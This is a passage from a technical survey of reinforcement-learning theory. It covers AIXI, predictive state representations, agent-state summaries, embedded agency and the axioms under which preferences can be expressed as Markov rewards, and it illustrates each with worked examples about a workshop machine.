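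a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] W,

where W is the sum of 2^{−ℓ(q)} over every program q that would produce the observations and rewards o₁r₁…o_m r_m in response to the actions a₁…a_m. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and a fixed universal computer U runs the programs.

The weight W serves as a belief. Suppose only two programs could describe the workshop's inspections. One is 10 bits long and never sounds the alarm, and the other is 13 bits long and sounds it at every third inspection. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. After two silent inspections, both programs still fit the observations, so AIXI gives silence a probability of 8/9 at the third. If the alarm sounds, AIXI drops the first program because it no longer fits. Systems that behave randomly need no separate treatment, because AIXI can represent them as mixtures of deterministic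 programs.

The alternating maxima and sums in the formula are Bellman's backward induction, with complete histories as the states.

This way of weighting programs works extremely well for prediction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem that if a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a number proportional to √E. The guarantees for action are weaker. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. In other work from 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, so it does not set AIXI apart.

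No computer can run AIXI. Finding W requires determining which programs produce a given sequence, but some programs run for ever without producing the next symbol, and no general method can identify these in advance. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter proved that the standard version, with a discounted and endless future, is not. If it were limit-computable, a program could print guesses that eventually settled on the right answer, though nobody would know when they had.

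They found two obstacles to computing the best action. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and confirming the tie may take forever, even though either action would do. The standard definition of value also assumes that the interaction never ends, and this condition is too hard to compute. An agent can avoid the first problem by accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best, and the second by using a different definition of value. With both changes, the agent is limit-computable.

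*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also describes a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most time t. Its running time is of the order of t × 2^l, and for 100-bit programs 2^l is already about 10³⁰. Practical approximations use a much smaller class of systems. One of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

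### States made of predictions

AIXI allows for any computable system but needs more computation as a result. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed a compromise called predictive state representations, which keep the idea of a state but define it entirely by what the agent could observe.

The basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions and observations such as "inspect, alarm, inspect, alarm". The prediction for a test is the probability of its observations if the agent takes its actions. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) explains that knowing the predictions for all possible tests means knowing everything there is to know about the state.

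There are infinitely many tests, but the predictions for a few may determine the rest. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, imagine a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the test's prediction after that history. If the table has rank k, then all its columns can be computed as weighted sums of just k of them. The tests in those k columns are the core tests, and their predictions serve as the state.

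For the workshop, k is 2. The core tests can be "inspect, alarm", with prediction p, and "inspect, silence", with prediction 1 − p. The prediction for two alarms in a row is then

0.91p − 0.09(1 − p).

At the start p is 0.34, so two alarms have a probability of 0.25. After one alarm, p becomes 0.25/0.34 = 0.74, the same figure as before. The expected profit from running the machine is 13.75 − 37.5p, which gives the correct value of 1 at the start. The owner can therefore do everything with p that the earlier sections did with the probability of a fault.

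The negative weight in this formula explains why these models cover more systems than POMDPs do. Singh and colleagues proved that a POMDP with k states never needs more than k core tests, but the converse is false. Herbert Jaeger had found a system with a table of rank 3 that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce, because a POMDP builds its predictions from probabilities, which cannot be negative.

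Predictive states also improve on remembering only the last n steps. If the owner hears an alarm during an inspection and then idles the machine for n days, the last n steps are the same as if the inspection had been silent, but p is still 0.74 after the alarm and 0.14 after silence.

Singh and colleagues expected these models to be easier to learn from data than POMDPs because they refer only to actions and observations. But while the table describes any system, its small rank is an assumption, which is surely false for something like the web.

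### Agents that keep a summary

A complex system may therefore have no compact exact state, predictive or hidden. An agent with limited memory must still keep some summary of its history. Dong and colleagues call everything the agent retains its agent state. Part of it describes the present situation, and the agent updates this part by a fixed rule,

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, O_{t+1}).

This summary needn't have the Markov property. Another part of the agent state holds what the agent has learned, in this case its Q-values and the number of times it has tried each action in each situation.

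The loss from using a summary depends on which histories it merges. Dong and colleagues define distortion as the largest difference in the optimal value of the same action between two histories with the same summary. Suppose the workshop's owner remembers only the latest signal and cares only about today's profit. After many alarms, another alarm means the machine is almost certainly faulty, and running it is worth about −20. After many silent inspections, an alarm is probably false, and running the machine is worth nearly 10. The summary is "alarm" in both cases, so the distortion is close to 30. If the owner kept the number of alarms minus the number of silent inspections, the distortion would be zero, because this difference determines the probability of a fault.

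Dong and colleagues proved that the average reward of their agent, a form of Q-learning, eventually falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion. This holds if the average reward of the best policy based on the summary can be estimated in finite time. The distortion is the largest value over all planning horizons beyond a certain length. In some systems, every policy based on the summary falls short by at least the distortion, so the result is within a factor of four of the best possible guarantee. The time the agent needs depends on the number of summaries and actions, not on how complicated the system is.

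One example is a service station with at most one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and has an even chance of finishing at each step, while fast service always takes one step and costs $0.50. The arrival rate depends on the station's reputation, which is set by the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation.

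The best policy is always to serve fast, which earns $0.50 per step. Dong and colleagues compared their agent with two simpler ones that start with slow service. The first assumes a fixed arrival rate, and the second tries fast service on a small fraction of customers to see whether profits improve. Both stick with slow service. Occasional fast service achieves little because one long wait among the last twelve spoils the station's reputation. The Q-learning agent adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried, and over 200 simulations it learned on average to earn more than slow service does.

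Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the bound on average loss is uninformative whenever the distortion exceeds a quarter. Even with no distortion, the bound shrinks only as the inverse fifth root of time, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as long.

Dong and colleagues still judge their agent against the best average reward that any policy could earn. Bowling and Elelimy doubt that this standard suits an agent that must keep learning forever in a world much larger than itself. Such an agent can't restart the world to try a policy again, and there may be no fixed policy worth converging to. In Bowling and Elelimy's model, the agent sorts histories into finitely many states of its own, and a learning rule picks a policy over those states after every step.

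One way to judge the agent is by its regret about particular changes, called deviations, such as replacing whatever policy the rule picks with one fixed policy. From each history the agent reached, the regret is the difference between what it would expect to earn over the next H steps with the deviation and without it. The agent is "hindsight rational" if the average difference goes to zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

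One objection is that nobody can know what the agent would have earned otherwise. Bowling and Elelimy answer that an agent that randomises enough can estimate this from its own experience, by giving more weight to the occasions when it happened to act as the deviation would have. They concede a second objection, that the measure doesn't rank agents, because two agents reach different histories. For example, if running a faulty machine could wreck it beyond repair, an owner who wrecked it in the first week and idled from then on would have almost no average regret, because no deviation earns anything from a wrecked machine.

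### Memory outside the agent

An agent with limited memory can also store information in the system. An owner who remembers only the latest observation could chalk a cross on the machine after an alarm on Monday, and the cross would still show on Wednesday that there had been an alarm.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page corner knows that the page was once unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one observation from that history without losing any information about the next observation.

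They then tested whether artifacts let agents manage with less memory. The agents had to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each marked with a faint pattern of noise, and saw only the squares around them. The simplest agents were Q-learners with between 16 and 576 adjustable weights for each action. In some trials, the shortest path to the goal was visible on the floor. Over 30 runs, agents with 16 weights and a visible path earned more reward than agents with 64 weights and no path. Agents with fewer than 256 weights reached the goal reliably when the path was visible but didn't reach it otherwise.

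Other marks also helped. Agents with 256 weights and either a randomly wandering path or a few geometric landmarks did better than agents with 400 weights and no marks. Small neural networks benefited from most of the marks, but not from a path that led towards the goal and then turned away.

The experimenters painted these marks in advance, so the marks record nothing the agent did and work more like signposts than memories. The last experiment is closer to the chalk cross, because the agent left a trail that slowly faded. Its reward did not encourage it to make or follow one. Agents with 256 weights and a trail did significantly better than larger agents without one. For agents with 400 weights the evidence was weak (a significance level of 0.11), so the support for memory in the strict sense comes mainly from one size of agent.

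### Plasticity and empowerment

The functions π and ρ have the same form, since each takes a history and gives probabilities for the next symbol. Hutter remarked in 2003 that only the reward breaks this symmetry. Abel, Bowling and colleagues built a theory on this observation in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025).

An agent's empowerment is the influence of its actions on its later observations. Its plasticity is the influence of its observations on its later actions. Abel and colleagues measure both in bits, with a generalised form of a quantity called directed information. For a sequence X that may influence a sequence Y, this is

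I(X₁; Y₁) + I(X₁X₂; Y₂ | Y₁) + I(X₁X₂X₃; Y₃ | Y₁Y₂) + …,

where each term is the amount by which knowing X so far reduces the uncertainty about the next Y, given the earlier Ys.

A fixed plan has no plasticity. The workshop's best two-day policy, to inspect and then run the machine unless the alarm sounds, has a plasticity of 0.92 bits, which is the full uncertainty of a signal with probabilities 0.34 and 0.66. The opposite policy, to run the machine only if the alarm sounds, also has a plasticity of 0.92 bits. The first policy is worth 4.7 and the second −5.7, so plasticity measures how much an agent responds, regardless of how well it responds.

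Because agent and system are interchangeable, the agent's plasticity equals the system's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's system, and Bob can respond to Alice only as much as Alice can influence him. Abel and colleagues also proved that when an agent's plasticity and empowerment are measured over the same intervals, their sum cannot exceed a fixed limit. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is roughly one bit per step.

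They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light is on or off at random, so the mouse can learn much from seeing it but can't control it. In the room at the other end, the lever completely controls the light, so seeing the light teaches the mouse nothing beyond what its own action determined. An agent can alternate between the two conditions but can't have both in full at once.

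Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, under this definition, every agent in a deterministic system has zero plasticity, because the agent's actions determine its observations. Even a Q-learner that gradually masters a deterministic maze would count as entirely unresponsive. Measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory, instead of its actions, may avoid this problem.

### An agent inside its system

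In all these models, the system can affect the agent only by sending it observations, so nothing that happens can alter the function π. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. Real agents are part of the system they act on. For example, someone can rewrite a robot's program, and the chip it runs on can overheat.

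Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list three difficulties for an agent that is part of its environment. The environment is no longer a function that takes the agent's action as input. Any model the agent has must fit inside the world it describes. The agent must also reason about itself as a physical thing, with parts that can be modified and "can work at cross purposes". AIXI fails on the second point because it considers only computable systems and is not computable itself, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI.

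In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed models with several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme model, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe, and the computer can overwrite them like any other bits. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

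The simplest reply is that the boundary is a modelling choice. Sutton and Barto's rule assigns everything the agent can't change at will to the system, and this can include the agent's own hardware. Suppose the workshop's program runs on a computer that a faulty machine may burn out. The modeller can choose a ρ under which every command after a burn-out leads to a blank observation and no reward. The modeller can also represent someone rewriting the program by choosing a ρ under which the system carries out different commands from the ones the agent sends.

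This reply covers more cases than the objection suggests, but it has two drawbacks. First, after a rewrite, the new program belongs to the system, so the agent has to predict something that may be as complicated as itself. Second, some decision rule always remains outside the system, where it runs without error, takes no time and affects nothing except through its actions. These assumptions are harmless in the workshop, but they poorly describe an agent whose rivals can read its code. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the boundary among the questions that remain open partly because the field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent.

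Another reply is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as products of the same world. Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct version, in which AIXI's weights apply to whole histories. In a system that repeats each action back to the agent, ordinary AIXI quickly learns the pattern, but for some sequences of actions the new predictor never does. Actions now count as evidence about which program is running, so a strange enough sequence can keep misleading it. No computer program can generate such a sequence, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic systems, but whether it also works in random ones is an open problem.

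A more complete repair uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. With such an oracle, an agent like AIXI is one of the things it can consider, so it can form accurate beliefs about copies of itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

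*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and everything around it. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect, whereas one that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same way, and so cooperates.

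The drawback of using histories in place of states is that it relies on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of choice that recommends the action that would be the best news. If an owner has usually left the machine idle on days when it was faulty, idling is bad news about the machine, even though it does not damage it. An owner who follows the theory must therefore include everything already known about the machine in the history before treating the next action as a sign of its condition.

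## Which preferences a reward function can express, from 2019

An agent's designer has to express a goal as a reward, whether the agent describes its system by states or by histories. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is always possible. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups of researchers worked out what conditions a preference must satisfy for a reward to express it. An economist had answered a simpler version of the question in 1960.

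### Koopmans's axioms

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans considered an agent that ranks endless programmes of consumption, with no uncertainty. Koopmans made five assumptions:

- A continuous utility function represents the agent's ranking of programmes.
- Consumption in the first period makes a difference to the agent in at least some comparisons.
- The ranking of first-period amounts doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of futures doesn't depend on the first period.
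- If two programmes share their first period, the agent ranks them as it would after dropping that period and moving everything else forward. Koopmans called this stationarity.
- There is a best programme and a worst one.

It follows that the utility of a programme depends only on the utility of its first period and the utility of the rest, where the agent values the rest as if it started today. If later consumption also doesn't affect the ranking of amounts for the first two periods taken together, the utility becomes a discounted sum,

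u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …,

with a single discount factor γ.

Stationarity rules out the preferences of the owner who kept putting off a repair. The owner valued the repair at 4 the day before but at −2 on the day itself, and valued idling at 0 both times. Adding the same idle day to the start of both plans, repairing and idling, therefore reverses their ranking.

### Why one discount factor is too few

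Koopmans's periods differ only in how much the agent consumes, but the steps of a decision process can differ in other ways. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference that seems rational. Pitis added conditions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and derived a discount factor that can depend on the state and action.

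Suppose the workshop's owner discounts by 0.9 a day, so that a sound machine is worth 100 and a faulty one 78. If the next step is an ordinary day, the difference of 22 between them is worth 19.8 today. If the next step is a two-week shutdown, the difference is worth only 22 × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 5, and if it is the sale of the workshop, the difference is worth nothing. Only the discount factor can change the difference in this way, because a reward for the step adds the same amount whichever machine comes afterwards.

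The modeller could keep one factor by dividing the shutdown into fourteen steps and adding a state in which the workshop is sold and earns nothing more. This changes the description of the system to suit the reward, a common fix for the harder cases below.

### Goals as sets of policies

In 2021, Abel and colleagues asked whether a designer, Alice, can always find a reward that expresses the task she has in mind for an agent, Bob. Alice can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. Her reward must be Markov, which means that it depends only on the latest step. For a set of acceptable policies, the reward succeeds if all of them have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.

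They found tasks of all three kinds that no Markov reward can express. Their first example has a state that the agent never reaches. In the workshop, the faulty state is also never reached if the machine starts sound, because a sound machine never breaks. Suppose the only acceptable policy is to run a sound machine and repair a faulty one. Running a sound machine and idling a faulty one produces exactly the same events, so the two policies have the same return under every reward.

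In the second, more serious example, the agent has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Suppose the landlord lets the owner run the machine on exactly one of two days, Monday or Tuesday, and doesn't mind which. Let the rewards be *a* for running and *b* for idling on Monday, and *c* for running and *d* for idling on Tuesday.

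| Monday | Tuesday | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Idle | a + d | Yes |
| Idle | Run | b + c | Yes |
| Run | Run | a + c | No |
| Idle | Idle | b + d | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies c and d by γ in both sums, so the sums remain equal. Abel and colleagues give a similar task for a robot on a grid: keep moving in the same direction, whichever one that is.

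Some tasks can be expressed only under a looser standard, where acceptable policies must earn more than unacceptable ones but need not be equally good. Suppose the choice on each of two days is to run or idle, and every policy is acceptable except idling on both days. No reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and also better than idling twice. But if running earns 1 and idling earns 0, running twice earns 2, running once earns 1 and never running earns 0.

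Alice can find out in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists. Each policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so her requirements are linear equations and inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, she only has to check that they beat every policy that differs from one of them in a single state. These checks are enough because, as in Howard's policy iteration, single-state improvements lead from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and this path must pass through one of the policies she checked. The search becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only a few values, such as 0 and 1.

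Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably stranger than the tasks people want done, so these shares don't measure how often designers will run into this problem.

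If Alice has just one deterministic policy in mind and doesn't mind ties, the problem disappears. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that she can give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with the policy and −1 for every other action, but she must already know what to do in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that the agent rarely finds the best policy in complex problems, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

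### Goals as rankings of what happens

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh started from preferences between lotteries over trajectories, which are finite sequences of states and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each trajectory has a utility, but the utilities of overlapping trajectories need not be related.

They therefore added an axiom of memorylessness, which resembles Koopmans's stationarity: the agent ranks two futures in the same way whatever trajectory led up to them. Let t be a single step and t·h the trajectory that starts with t and continues with h. By memorylessness, the utilities of h and of t·h rank all futures identically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is unique except for its scale and zero point, so one must be a rescaled version of the other:

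u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0.

Each step has a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t) that applies to all later rewards. The designer needs to specify only two numbers per step, rather than one per trajectory.

Because the multiplier varies, this still isn't an ordinary sum of rewards, and it allows some odd preferences. Suppose a trajectory has two halves. In the first half, the agent can earn 2 with a multiplier of 0.1 on later rewards, or 1 with a multiplier of 1. In the second half, it can earn 10 or 9. Taken separately, 2 is better than 1 and 10 is better than 9. But the two better halves together are worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the two worse halves are worth 1 + 1 × 9 = 10.

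A stronger axiom, additivity, forces every multiplier to be 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. An even stronger axiom applies when the agent cares only about where it starts and ends, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state. This has the same form as Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping bonus without discounting, but here it is the agent's whole goal.

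The 2022 memorylessness axiom also excludes a multiplier of 0, as in the sale of the workshop, because all futures are equally good after the sale. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) amended the axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* to allow events that end the process.

### The reward hypothesis made precise

Bowling and colleagues gave each phrase of Sutton's hypothesis an exact meaning, using histories instead of states. A step t is now an observation and the action that follows it. They made four assumptions:

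1. A goal is a preference relation between probability distributions over finite histories. It doesn't mention the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur.
2. The agent likes policy π₁ at least as much as π₂ if there is some N such that, after any n ≥ N steps, it likes the distribution of histories under π₁ at least as much as the one under π₂.
3. Each step has a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The value of a policy after n steps is the expected value of r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, up to the nth reward, and one policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high for every n from some point on.
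4. The hypothesis is true if, for any goal, some r and γ rank policies exactly as the goal does.

The third assumption covers the usual kinds of problem. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent compares total or average rewards. If γ(t) is a constant below 1, the agent discounts future rewards, and if γ(t) is sometimes 0, the process has separate episodes. The rule "from some point on" lets the agent compare endless processes without discounting, but it leaves some policies unranked. For example, one policy might earn 10 on every odd day and nothing on even days, while another earns 7 on the first day and 5 on every later day. Their running totals are 10, 10, 20, 20 and 7, 12, 17, 22, and the lead changes every day forever, so the rule ranks neither policy above the other.

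### What the four older axioms give

If a goal satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is always a reward that expresses it. The designer can define the reward for step t after history h as the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Summing these differences over a whole history cancels the intermediate utilities, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. The sum of rewards therefore ranks everything correctly with no further axiom.

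This supports the hypothesis only weakly. In the earlier example, the owner needs at least 15 by the end of the week, with a utility of 1 for reaching 15 and 0 otherwise. A job that earns 10 has a reward of 0 if it is the first job and 1 if the owner already has 10, so the agent can't calculate the reward from the job alone. In general, the reward depends on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. The result also reveals little about goals, because any utility function can be written as a sum of its own changes.

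### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. It relies on how choices between lotteries can reveal the strength of a preference. If an agent prefers A to B as strongly as it prefers C to D, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so it is indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or D and a fair coin toss for B or C. Lotteries with uneven odds can express other ratios between the strengths of two preferences.

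The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for every step t and all distributions over histories A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A.

Putting the same step t in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t), whatever the futures are. If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. The agent goes through t with probability one half in either case, and it doesn't mind which future t delays, even if it likes one much more than the other.

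Suppose the owner discounts by 0.9, t is an idle day, A is a day that earns 10 and B is another idle day. Then t·A is worth 9 and t·B is worth 0. The probabilities are 1/1.9 = 0.526 and 0.474, so the first lottery is worth 0.526 × 9 = 4.74 and the second 0.474 × 10 = 4.74. The owner who puts off repairs fails the test because, for that owner, repairing is worth 2 less than idling today but 4 more after an idle day, so γ(t) would have to be 4/(−2) = −2.

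Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r and a discount function γ with values between 0 and 1 such that expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The discount function is the one in the axiom, and r is unique apart from its scale.

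The proof is short. By the first four axioms there is a utility function, and its zero point is free, so let the empty history have utility 0. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that contains only t. Now apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B the empty history. The two lotteries have equal utility, which means that

u(t·h)/(1 + γ(t)) = r(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1 + γ(t)),

and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula. In the other direction, the formula makes u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equal to r(t) for every A. It is therefore the same for A and B, and rearranging that equation gives the axiom. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

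Bowling and colleagues also describe how to build the reward by asking the agent about lotteries. The designer first finds r(t), then the utility of taking the step twice, which is r(t) + γ(t)r(t). The discount factor is the second number divided by the first, minus 1. If one day's running is worth 10 and two days' running is worth 19, γ is 0.9. This formula doesn't work for a step with zero reward, such as an idle day, so the designer must ask about that step followed by a different future.

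Given the other four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to the 2022 additivity axiom when γ(t) is fixed at 1. It is equivalent to the 2022 memorylessness axiom when γ(t) can be any positive number, so Bowling and colleagues add the requirement that no step makes later events matter more.

Their framework also separates the two examples from 2021. The task with the unreachable state breaks the second assumption because it ranks two policies that produce identical histories, which seems a good reason to reject the task as a goal. The landlord's rule breaks the fifth axiom. Under this rule, it is better to idle on Tuesday after running on Monday, and to run on Tuesday after idling on Monday. No γ(t) can produce both preferences from one fixed preference about Tuesday. Since the landlord's rule is not irrational, the failure is a limitation of Markov rewards rather than a flaw in the goal.

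### The agent's goals and the designer's

So far, the preferences have belonged to the agent that acts. Bowling and colleagues call these "subjective goals". They use "objective goals" for the preferences of a designer who watches the agent. The designer has a separate stream of observations, which may contain more than the agent's. The same theorem applies, but the five axioms now concern the designer's histories, and the reward depends on what the designer observes.

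For example, the workshop's program may receive only alarms, while the owner can check the machine's condition. The reward for running the machine is then 10 or −20, depending on its condition, which the program didn't observe. The owner can also apply the discount before sending the rewards, so that equal profits become rewards of 10, 9 and 8.1, and the program only has to add them up.

The designer can also add memory to the observations. Under the landlord's rule, the designer can record whether the machine ran on Monday, treat "Tuesday after running" and "Tuesday after idling" as different observations, and give a reward of 1 on Tuesday if the two days differ. The fifth axiom then holds. Since an observation can include the history, the theorem's restriction to the latest step is only as strict as the limit on what a step may contain.

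People's choices often break the older axioms, as in Allais's problem. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is separate from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This helps a designer who can think carefully about what to ask for, but it is less useful to an observer who infers a reward from behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward may describe an agent badly if the agent's preferences don't fit the axioms.

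### Constraints

Designers often want to maximize one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the owner can work in three ways, each with a profit and a safety score.

| Way of working | Profit | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1 |
| Normal | 4 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 |

The owner wants the highest expected profit with an expected safety score of at least 0, and prefers anything within this limit to anything outside it, so they prefer normal work to fast work. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the owner must work carefully or may choose between normal and fast work. Choosing fast work then gives an expected profit of 5 and a score of 0, which is within the limit, while choosing normal work gives a profit of only 2. Mixing both options with the same alternative, careful work, has reversed the owner's preference, so independence fails.

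The owner's preferences also violate continuity. The owner ranks normal work first, careful work second and fast work third. Continuity requires some mixture of normal and fast work to be exactly as good as careful work. But any chance of fast work puts the mixture outside the limit, which makes it worse than careful work. Without that chance, the mixture is normal work, which is better than careful work.

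The best plan is to toss a coin between fast and careful work, but adding a multiple λ of the safety score to the profit cannot make the agent prefer that plan. The reward becomes 10 − λ for fast work, 4 for normal work and λ for careful work. The agent always works fast and breaks the limit if λ is below 5, and always works carefully and makes no profit if λ is above 5. At exactly 5, fast work, careful work and the coin toss all have the same expected reward.

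Bowling and colleagues point out another oddity of such goals. Before the coin toss, the owner plans to work fast if allowed to choose. Once the toss has given the owner that choice, working fast breaks the limit when judged from that point on. The owner must either abandon the plan or, like McClennen's resolute agent, justify it by a toss result that didn't happen. Bowling and colleagues find this harder to accept than a failure of independence in general.

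If the owner cares about the safety score that actually accumulates and can assign a finite penalty to falling below the limit, the utility depends on the history and all four older axioms hold. Including the running score in the state restores the fifth. If the limit instead applies to the average over all possible outcomes, the designer needs a method for constrained problems. Such methods exist, but the best policy may have to randomise, and the best policy that depends only on the state may change with the starting state.

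### Aversion to risk

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is to maximize the mean of the total reward minus three times the total's variance.

| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| The opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

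The best choice depends on the first reward, so a policy that doesn't remember it can't be optimal. Bowling and colleagues give this example without the numbers. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state. Abel and colleagues instead say in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that risk-sensitive goals conflict with the independence axiom.

For this goal, the second diagnosis is more fundamental. The agent prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1. But a coin toss between 2 and 0 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, which scores −2, while a coin toss between 1 and 0 scores −0.25. So the agent prefers 1 to 2 when each comes with an even chance of nothing. A larger state lets the agent carry out its best policy, but no reward can rank all gambles this way. Turning down a better prize at the same odds is also hard to defend, so the designer should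 probably choose another objective.

The usual alternative in economics is a utility function that flattens as the total rises. Skalse and Abate's example is a preference for a certain 5 over an even chance of 11. If utility is the square root of the total, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. This utility function satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth. Suppose a step earns 9, so r(t) = 3. If later rewards total 16, their utility is 4 and the utility of the full 25 is 5, so 5 = 3 + 4γ and γ = 0.5. If later rewards total 40, the utility of the full 49 is 7 and γ is 0.63. The fifth axiom requires γ to be the same in both cases.

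Skalse and Abate studied Markov rewards with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. They proved that if two such rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, the return from one is a positive multiple of the return from the other, plus a constant. So a designer can't build in caution by replacing a reward with one whose return is a curved function of the original return. The result covers all conceivable sequences, but in an environment where every path is different, like the branches of a tree, a designer could build in caution by adjusting the rewards on each branch. This would require detailed knowledge of the environment.

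A reward function can express one curved utility if the discount factor can vary from step to step. Suppose the utility of an undiscounted total x is 1 − e^(−x/10). A step that earns 10 then has a reward r = 0.63 and a discount factor γ = 0.37, and two such steps are worth 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.86, which is the correct utility of 20. The more the agent earns, the less later earnings matter. A step that loses 20 has γ = 7.4, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem covers it but Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't.

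For other utilities, the repair is to put past rewards into the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a quantity called stock, which changes by the rule

c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the stock on the same scale as the rewards still to come. With γ = 0.9 and no initial stock, two rewards of 10 bring it to 11.1 and then 23.5. The discounted return so far is 10 + 9 = 19, and 19/0.9² = 23.5. An agent that sees its stock needs no other memory of its rewards to pursue many goals, such as improving the average of its worst results or keeping its return near a target. The method works backwards like Bellman's but stores the whole probability distribution of returns, because these goals depend on more than the average return. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one program to play the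 video game Pong and could then direct it to finish with different scores that they chose.

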